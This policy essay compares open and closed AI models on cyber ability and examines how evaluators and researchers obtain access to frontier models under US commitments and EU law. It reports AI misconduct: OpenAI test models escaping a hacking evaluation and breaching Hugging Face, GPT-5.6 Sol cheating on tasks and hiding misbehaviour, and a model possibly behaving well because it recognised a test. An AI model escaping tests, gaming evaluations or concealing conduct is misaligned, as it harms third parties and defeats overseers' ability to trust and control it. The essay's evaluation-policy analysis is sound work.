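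If a company withholds a model, people who depend on open weights have to wait until someone publishes a comparable one. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, measured this wait for general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each important open model, he counted how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

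The lag for Kimi was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It grew over the following 29 days only because time passed, and it will keep growing by a day each day until a better open model appears. The estimated lag will therefore be much longer just before a major open release than just after it.

In October, the research group Epoch AI found a longer lag for cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on an index of cyber ability as the best closed models had done six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI compared models on narrow hacking tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks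 that a model tries to break into.

Mozilla used data from METR on the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model can complete half the time. From these data Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months implies that they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones could:

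2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

| Estimate | Open model | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability; closed models on public sale | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | The best at each time | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models as a group | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
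| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking tasks and cyber ranges | 4–7 months |

Raschka's figure and Epoch's cyber figure differ partly because they cover different abilities. Closed models had improved unusually quickly at hacking that spring, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen on its cyber ranges. Another reason is that Epoch published its estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available, so GLM-5.3 was still the best open model on its list. Raschka also counted only closed models that the public could use, and open models lag further behind companies' internal models.

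AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, although neither completed the hardest range. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its partners on 9 June, and about five months later anyone with suitable hardware could download Kimi, a model of similar hacking ability. Anthropic's first partners had used Mythos Preview since April, so their head start over attackers using open-weight models was at most about seven months.

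That evidence counts against the claim in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) that restriction was already pointless in June because open models had closed the gap. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open model in cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Uren's argument is much stronger now, because withholding a model with the abilities of Mythos 5 keeps little from an attacker who can run Kimi.

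The lag is also an imperfect measure of protection. Attackers may use a closed model through a stolen or resold account instead of waiting for an open one. And not everyone can use an open model well as soon as it is released, since the largest ones need expensive hardware.

### What attackers did in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers took software that security professionals had built to test defences and connected it to a model, which then searched for weaknesses around the clock. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost to the wide availability of this software and of "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One of the tools was reportedly used in an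 October attack on the European Commission.

This is the best evidence that open models contribute to real attacks, but it does not isolate their contribution. The resellers offer access to company-hosted models, so some attackers would probably have switched to those models if no open model had existed. Others might have given up, because resold access costs more or a company might close the account. The NCSC did not publish how many attacks relied on each source, so nobody can estimate how many a ban on open weights would have prevented.

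The agency also wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Supporters of open models can fairly conclude that better basic security would do more against these attacks than withholding a model. But preventable attacks still harm organisations that don't follow good practice. A forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes, and millions of organisations have such passwords. For them, cheaper and faster search is a real marginal risk even without new techniques.

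Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that British officials had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of flaws that software companies were finding. The two statements need not conflict. The attacks that increased used familiar weaknesses, and attackers may not have learned of most of the newly discovered flaws. Some criminals who would have attacked anyway may also have switched to AI tools, so AI-assisted attacks could rise without an increase in the total number of attacks.

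Other indicators are harder to interpret. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some security firms had so many incidents that they turned clients away, but not every firm reported the same strain. A run of critical flaws made public in October, which some people called "Black October", prompted the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert to re-examine his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He guesses that people were mostly putting more effort into repairing the internet, and he reads the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. He may be right, but a count of published flaws can't confirm it, because the count rises whether defenders or attackers find the flaws first.

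### What defenders gained

Project Glasswing's first partners had found 10,000 serious flaws by June. This is the most impressive published result of restricted access, but it doesn't show how many flaws were fixed. Later figures do cover fixes, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of restriction. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone. By then many other models could also find flaws, so those patches can't all be credited to Mythos.

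In a month-long UK government trial, teams used AI models to look for weaknesses in nine government organisations and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £1,400 per organisation. The models traced flaws across the boundaries between services, which conventional scanners can't do. Staff repaired every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws the models found. The £13,000 excludes staff time spent checking and repairing the flaws, which is usually the larger expense. The trial also did not compare these organisations with similar ones that had no AI.

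Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet give AI as much freedom as attackers do. An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something, but a hospital whose agent shuts down the wrong server may harm its patients. This supports giving defenders a head start, but it also suggests that a head start of a few months is worth less than it appears, because careful organisations take longer to put a new model to use.

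Restriction can also hinder defence directly, as when closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on it in July.

### Harm that starts inside the company

That attack came from OpenAI's own models, not from a customer or someone who had downloaded a model. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and they left the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model available only inside the company. The internal model was the main driver of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI said the models broke in because they were trying to complete their cybersecurity tests.

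Limiting who could use the research model did not prevent this, because the people running it had permission to use it. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Better isolation of the test environment, closer monitoring and outside inspection would address this kind of harm.

These incidents weaken any claim that a model is safe because its developer has not released it. A policy that delays release without restricting internal use may even lengthen the period in which a company runs its most capable model with little outside scrutiny. However, the incidents do not weaken the case against publishing the weights of a dangerous model. If a model can break into another company's systems by accident, a criminal could presumably use it to do so on purpose.

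### Measurements that would decide it

Supporters of restriction can fairly argue that withholding Mythos-level hacking ability kept it from users of open models for about five months, during which defenders found and repaired many flaws. Opponents can reasonably reply that nobody has shown a fall in successful attacks, and that the attacks observed in Britain mostly exploited neglected security. In biology, the evidence is consistent with current models having either a negligible or a serious effect, so people's conclusions depend largely on how much weight they give to a catastrophe that has not happened.

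The most useful missing figures in cybersecurity are the shares of attacks that used open models, resold accounts and ordinary accounts. Incident responders can sometimes identify which was used from an attacker's tools, and national agencies could publish the totals without naming victims. A large share for open models would strengthen the case for restricting weights, while a large share for resold accounts would support better checks on customers, which closed developers could introduce without withholding anything from researchers.

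Developers could also test whether early access protects defenders. When a programme has more qualified applicants than places, as Anthropic's Red Team tier may, the company could admit them in random order and compare those admitted with those still waiting. Breaches are too rare to be a good measure. If early access halved the yearly chance of a serious breach from 10% to 5%, the comparison would need about 430 organisations in each group, and Glasswing had only about 200 in June. Measuring how many days organisations take to fix a flaw after finding it would reveal a difference much sooner. If fixes take longer than open models take to catch up, the head start ends before many defenders have benefited.

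For biology, researchers would need to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and several hundred people in each group. One group would have only the internet, another a closed model with its safeguards on, and a third an open model of similar ability. The difference in results between the last two groups would show the marginal risk of releasing the weights, which neither of the 2026 experiments measured. The trial could use harmless organisms that require the same skills. It would take months and have to be repeated as models improve, but it would cost far less than training a frontier model.

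## Who should decide who gets access?

Most serious studies of a model that outsiders cannot download, such as trials in which novices use it for biology, need the developer's cooperation. The developer usually decides who gets access and on what terms. A government can also demand access for its own staff or for experts it appoints. An EU law on online platforms entitles researchers to some kinds of data, even when the company would rather refuse. Evaluators have depended on developers' permission for several years. Governments' powers to demand access are much newer, and researchers' experience with their legal right comes almost entirely from social media.

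### What companies have given evaluators

The terms of access for outside evaluators depend on the company and the model. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, according to Charnock and colleagues. Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in the tests, but Apollo cautioned that it may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. More time might have helped Apollo investigate this.

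METR got much more from OpenAI in June 2026 for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reports that it had API access to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk, shared benchmark scores and described incidents of the model misbehaving inside the company.

METR still could not firmly estimate the length of software task, in hours of human work, that Sol completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and the estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts.

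| How METR counts cheating | Estimated task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models based partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. Even an evaluator with generous access took some of its key evidence from the company it was evaluating. METR also could not check whether models are learning to hide misbehaviour from OpenAI's monitoring. It thinks this check would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

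Apollo got less access from Anthropic that summer. Apollo said it did not have a version of Fable 5 without the filters on AI research. A METR researcher wrote that always having to work through those filters would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well a model does AI research. Anthropic may have had a good reason to refuse, or Apollo may not have asked. Outsiders cannot tell, because no public rule sets out what Apollo should have received.

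Evaluators can avoid depending on the developer for access when a model's weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations of most closed models as partnerships with their developers, but lists those of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having "no company involvement".

### Does dependence on goodwill silence evaluators?

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It also uses these for its research and engineering, so a company that withdrew them after a disagreement could disrupt far more than one evaluation.

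METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR discloses this and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

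The report is also good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends on. METR wrote that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and that the model concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI approved these statements. Still, readers see only the reports that companies approve, so they couldn't tell from those reports whether a company had blocked a conclusion.

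Goodwill may affect what evaluators complain about more than what they conclude. The METR researcher, who does not run evaluations, guessed that if a company denied METR necessary access, METR would object privately and would normally say so publicly in its report after the model's release. If the lack of access left open the possibility of an imminent catastrophe, METR would also tell the government. The researcher described METR as "not very adversarial" towards companies from day to day. Others in AI safety replied that it would be very bad if evaluators had agreed not to say, even once a model was on sale, whether they could use it without its filters.

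The case for letting evaluators disclose their access is strong. Saying whether an evaluator had the unfiltered version of a model reveals no trade secret, and readers need to know it to interpret the result. A company could write into every contract that the evaluator may always publish what access it requested and what it received. This would harm the company only if its refusals were hard to defend.

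### Washington's voluntary commitments

In the United States, the government influences access mostly through agreements with companies. In June, the government requested a limited preview of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI told officials which partners would take part. This gave officials a say in who could use the model, though no statute required OpenAI to consult them.

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI, with President Trump. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

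None of these steps lets an academic study a model or entitles the public to read an audit. The public could benefit indirectly if an auditor found a serious problem and the company fixed it. An auditor might also see far more than METR did, since it would examine the company's controls as well as a model. But each company hires its own auditor, which creates the same dependence as free tokens do, and the auditor also relies on the company for its fee. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that refused an auditor's demands would risk the government's displeasure but not a fine.

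### What the EU can demand for itself

The EU's AI Act gives officials a right of access that does not depend on the developer's agreement. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation the Act obliges it to keep, and any further information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state its purpose and set a deadline, and it can fine a company that gives false or misleading answers.

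Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

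The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there is almost no record of enforcement yet. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Academics can take part in an evaluation under Article 92 only if the Commission appoints them, and the Commission decides what they investigate. The study of whether a chatbot gives women with chest pain less urgent advice would have to wait until officials took an interest.

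### What counts as "appropriate" access

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following its code of practice or in another way. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, roughly the most capable models, promise to give enough independent evaluators free access after release. This includes the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already available. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' questions without consent.

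The code also forbids companies from retaliating against evaluators who test in good faith, and normally lets them publish within 30 working days. This is close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024, and the wait is much shorter than the 90 days usual in software security. But the code lets each company choose its evaluators, so it does little for a critic whom the company turns away.

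The code calls for "appropriate" access for the tests that companies use to assess risk. This may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. The code doesn't define these terms, and no regulator has to adopt Charnock and colleagues' reading. If the AI Office treated whatever companies already do as best practice, the companies would in effect set their own standard.

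The code is more precise about time, treating at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is about four times what Apollo and the UK institute had with Sonnet 4.5. Companies can reasonably object that a model may change a lot in the last month before release, so evaluators who start early may test something different from what the public gets. A company could address this by letting evaluators repeat the most important tests on the final version.

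The code also says that evaluation teams should have the version with the fewest safeguards, "as appropriate". Apollo's access to Fable 5 appears to have fallen short of that. But this was before the Commission could enforce the rules, and the company might have given the unfiltered version to another evaluator.

### How researchers can claim data by law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms and search engines, gives researchers a claim of their own. Article 40 applies to services that the Commission has designated as very large, which means that at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. A public authority, called a Digital Services Coordinator, decides on each application. For a company with its European base in Ireland, such as OpenAI, this is the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) and the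 European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe the procedure:

1. Researchers apply through an EU website, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the company is based. The first can give an opinion, but the second decides.
2. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to approve the application or explain its refusal, and can extend the deadline if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the start date and the method of access.
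3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes.
4. The coordinator rules on the changes within another 15 days. The company can propose mediation, but the result does not bind the coordinator.
5. The researchers receive the data, or analyse it in a secure setting from which they cannot remove it.

To become a "vetted researcher", an applicant has to meet seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests (disclosing them is not enough), disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also study a systemic risk in the EU or the measures against it, show that they need the data they request for the length of time they request it, and promise to publish the results free of charge.

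A civil society group that does scientific research can count as a research organisation. A journalist or artist who isn't affiliated with a research organisation cannot get private data, but can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service. Researchers outside the EU can in principle qualify too if they study risks within it, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

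A company can object only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It then has to propose another way to meet the researchers' purpose, according to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) adds that commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, though they may justify stricter conditions, such as a secure setting. These rules give researchers a much better starting point than a company's goodwill, because the company has to give reasons and somebody else judges them.

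### What "data" leaves out

Researchers may request any type of data they can show they need. The regulation's examples include records of what individual users saw, results of pre-launch tests of new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. For a chatbot, similar requests might cover conversations about health or a company's comparison of two versions of a model.

The law never defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that platforms exploit this by reducing "data" to aggregated, anonymous figures in datasets they have already prepared. A psychologist studying how months of conversation affect lonely users could learn little from such figures.

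It is also unclear whether "data" covers a model's weights or internal activity. A researcher could argue that the company holds these as data, but the company's trade-secret objection would be strongest there. Researchers who want to question a model also need permission to send thousands of prompts to a version that stays the same, which Article 40 does not mention. For the study of medical advice, researchers could use data obtained under Article 40 to learn how often people ask about chest pain and what the chatbot told them, but the controlled comparison of men and women would still depend on OpenAI's terms of use.

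Vetted researchers are not allowed to show the data to peer reviewers, and another team that wants to check the result has to apply for access itself. Journals may therefore have to accept findings that their reviewers cannot reproduce.

### What happened with social platforms

Researchers have used this procedure far less than they expected to. In September 2025, 103 researchers told the Irish regulator in a survey that they planned 602 requests in the first year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The portal opened at the end of October. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported that coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. That was about a twelfth of the planned number, with more than half the year gone. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of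 the first eight applications by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land (2026).

Even researchers who know the application process can be refused access. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their request for TikTok data on paid political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election, which they submitted on the day the portal opened. They work at Dutch universities and had taken part in earlier discussions of how Article 40 should work, and two members of their team had joined a pilot of the process. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application because it failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not even proved that its members were researchers, because the documents it submitted were in a language that was not official in Ireland.

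Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had treated the form like a grant application, when it is a legal request that a company can challenge in court, and they now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also defend the strict conditions, because the research concerns some of Europe's most serious vulnerabilities, such as threats to its elections. But a procedure that specialists in platform law failed to get through will favour large universities with legal departments, just as companies' own vetting favours established evaluators.

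The Irish regulator is also a bottleneck. In late 2025 it was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services. As of around June 2026, it had not yet sent any company a reasoned request, according to the law firm Matheson, which adds that companies can appeal against requests under Irish law. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

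The separate right to public data has a longer record, because the Commission enforces it directly. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2025) reports that X's terms of service forbade researchers to collect public posts independently, for example by scraping. X's procedure for granting access was also full of obstacles. The fine also covered two other breaches, involving X's paid verification badges and its archive of advertisements.

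The fine did not produce access quickly. The Commission published its preliminary findings in July 2024. Two years later it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). If X keeps to that schedule, researchers will get the access the law requires about two and a half years after the preliminary findings. Other companies may have moved sooner to avoid the same treatment. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025, but that October the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were still in breach.

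### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. It was the first generative AI service to come under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to the law firm Slaughter and May. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the service's risks every year, hire independent auditors and give vetted researchers access to data.

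The label is odd because, as Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, the DSA has no category for AI services. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers people partly by searching the web. The 159.1 million are users of its search function, but many conversations involve no search. When someone describes chest pain and ChatGPT replies from what it learned in training, it is not clear that researchers have a right to the record of that exchange.

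Vermeulen and Lemoine see two ways the rules could cover ChatGPT's chat function. OpenAI has to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and the chat function could be one of these. Even if it isn't, the model's design affects which sources the search function selects and how it presents them, so researchers would have grounds to look at the model too. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, and a conversation with a chatbot looks more like a private message. Vermeulen has argued since 2023 that ChatGPT belongs under these rules, so he has an interest in a broad reading, but he and Lemoine leave the question open.

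The right to public data is probably less useful for ChatGPT than for X, because most of what people write on X is visible to everyone, while most conversations with ChatGPT are visible only to the user and OpenAI. Someone outside a research organisation may therefore find little to collect.

Delay is also a problem. Suppose a team applies on 4 January 2027. The Irish regulator could take until late April to decide, and if OpenAI objected, the team might wait until late May for a ruling. That is tolerable for a study of past conversations, provided OpenAI still has them, but far too slow for testing a new model before its release. By then, OpenAI might also have replaced the model that prompted the study.

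For now, the right directly covers only OpenAI's ChatGPT. Claude has not been designated, so a researcher who finds the same fault in both chatbots could claim records from OpenAI but would have to ask Anthropic to share its records voluntarily.

### Matching the decision to the access

The developer knows its model best and can act fastest, but it also has the most to lose from a damaging finding. A regulator has less to lose but works slowly. Which of them should decide therefore depends on the kind of access.

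Researchers should not need anyone's approval for a study that only sends prompts to a public chatbot. A safe harbour with an independent appeal would protect them and still let the company stop real abuse.

Conversation records are different because users have the most at stake. A company might cite users' privacy to protect itself, and a researcher might underrate it. A public authority is better placed than either to weigh that privacy against the value of the research, and Article 40 is a sensible model for this despite its poor start. Many of its faults are practical. Coordinators could publish successful applications as examples and accept applications in common languages, and universities could share one approved secure setting instead of each designing its own.

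Tests before release can't wait 80 working days, so a regulator could approve evaluators in advance, against published criteria. Developers would have to give at least one of them access to every major model. The rules would set minimum terms, such as the code's 20 working days, a version without safeguards and the right to publish what access the evaluator had. Developers could add conditions to protect their weights, but they could not choose only evaluators they liked or withdraw access after a critical report. Public money or a levy on developers would have to fund the work, or evaluators would still depend on the companies' tokens.

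Governments can abuse this role as well. In June, the US government cut off foreign users without publishing its reasons. In Europe, the Commission is both a political body and the only enforcer of the DSA against the largest services, which Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) describes as a structural weakness. The United States has imposed visa bans on European officials involved in regulating technology and threatened trade measures, so the Commission might go easier on an American company for reasons unrelated to research. An independent agency would be less exposed to that pressure, and if researchers could challenge refusals in court, they would not have to rely on the agency to resist it.
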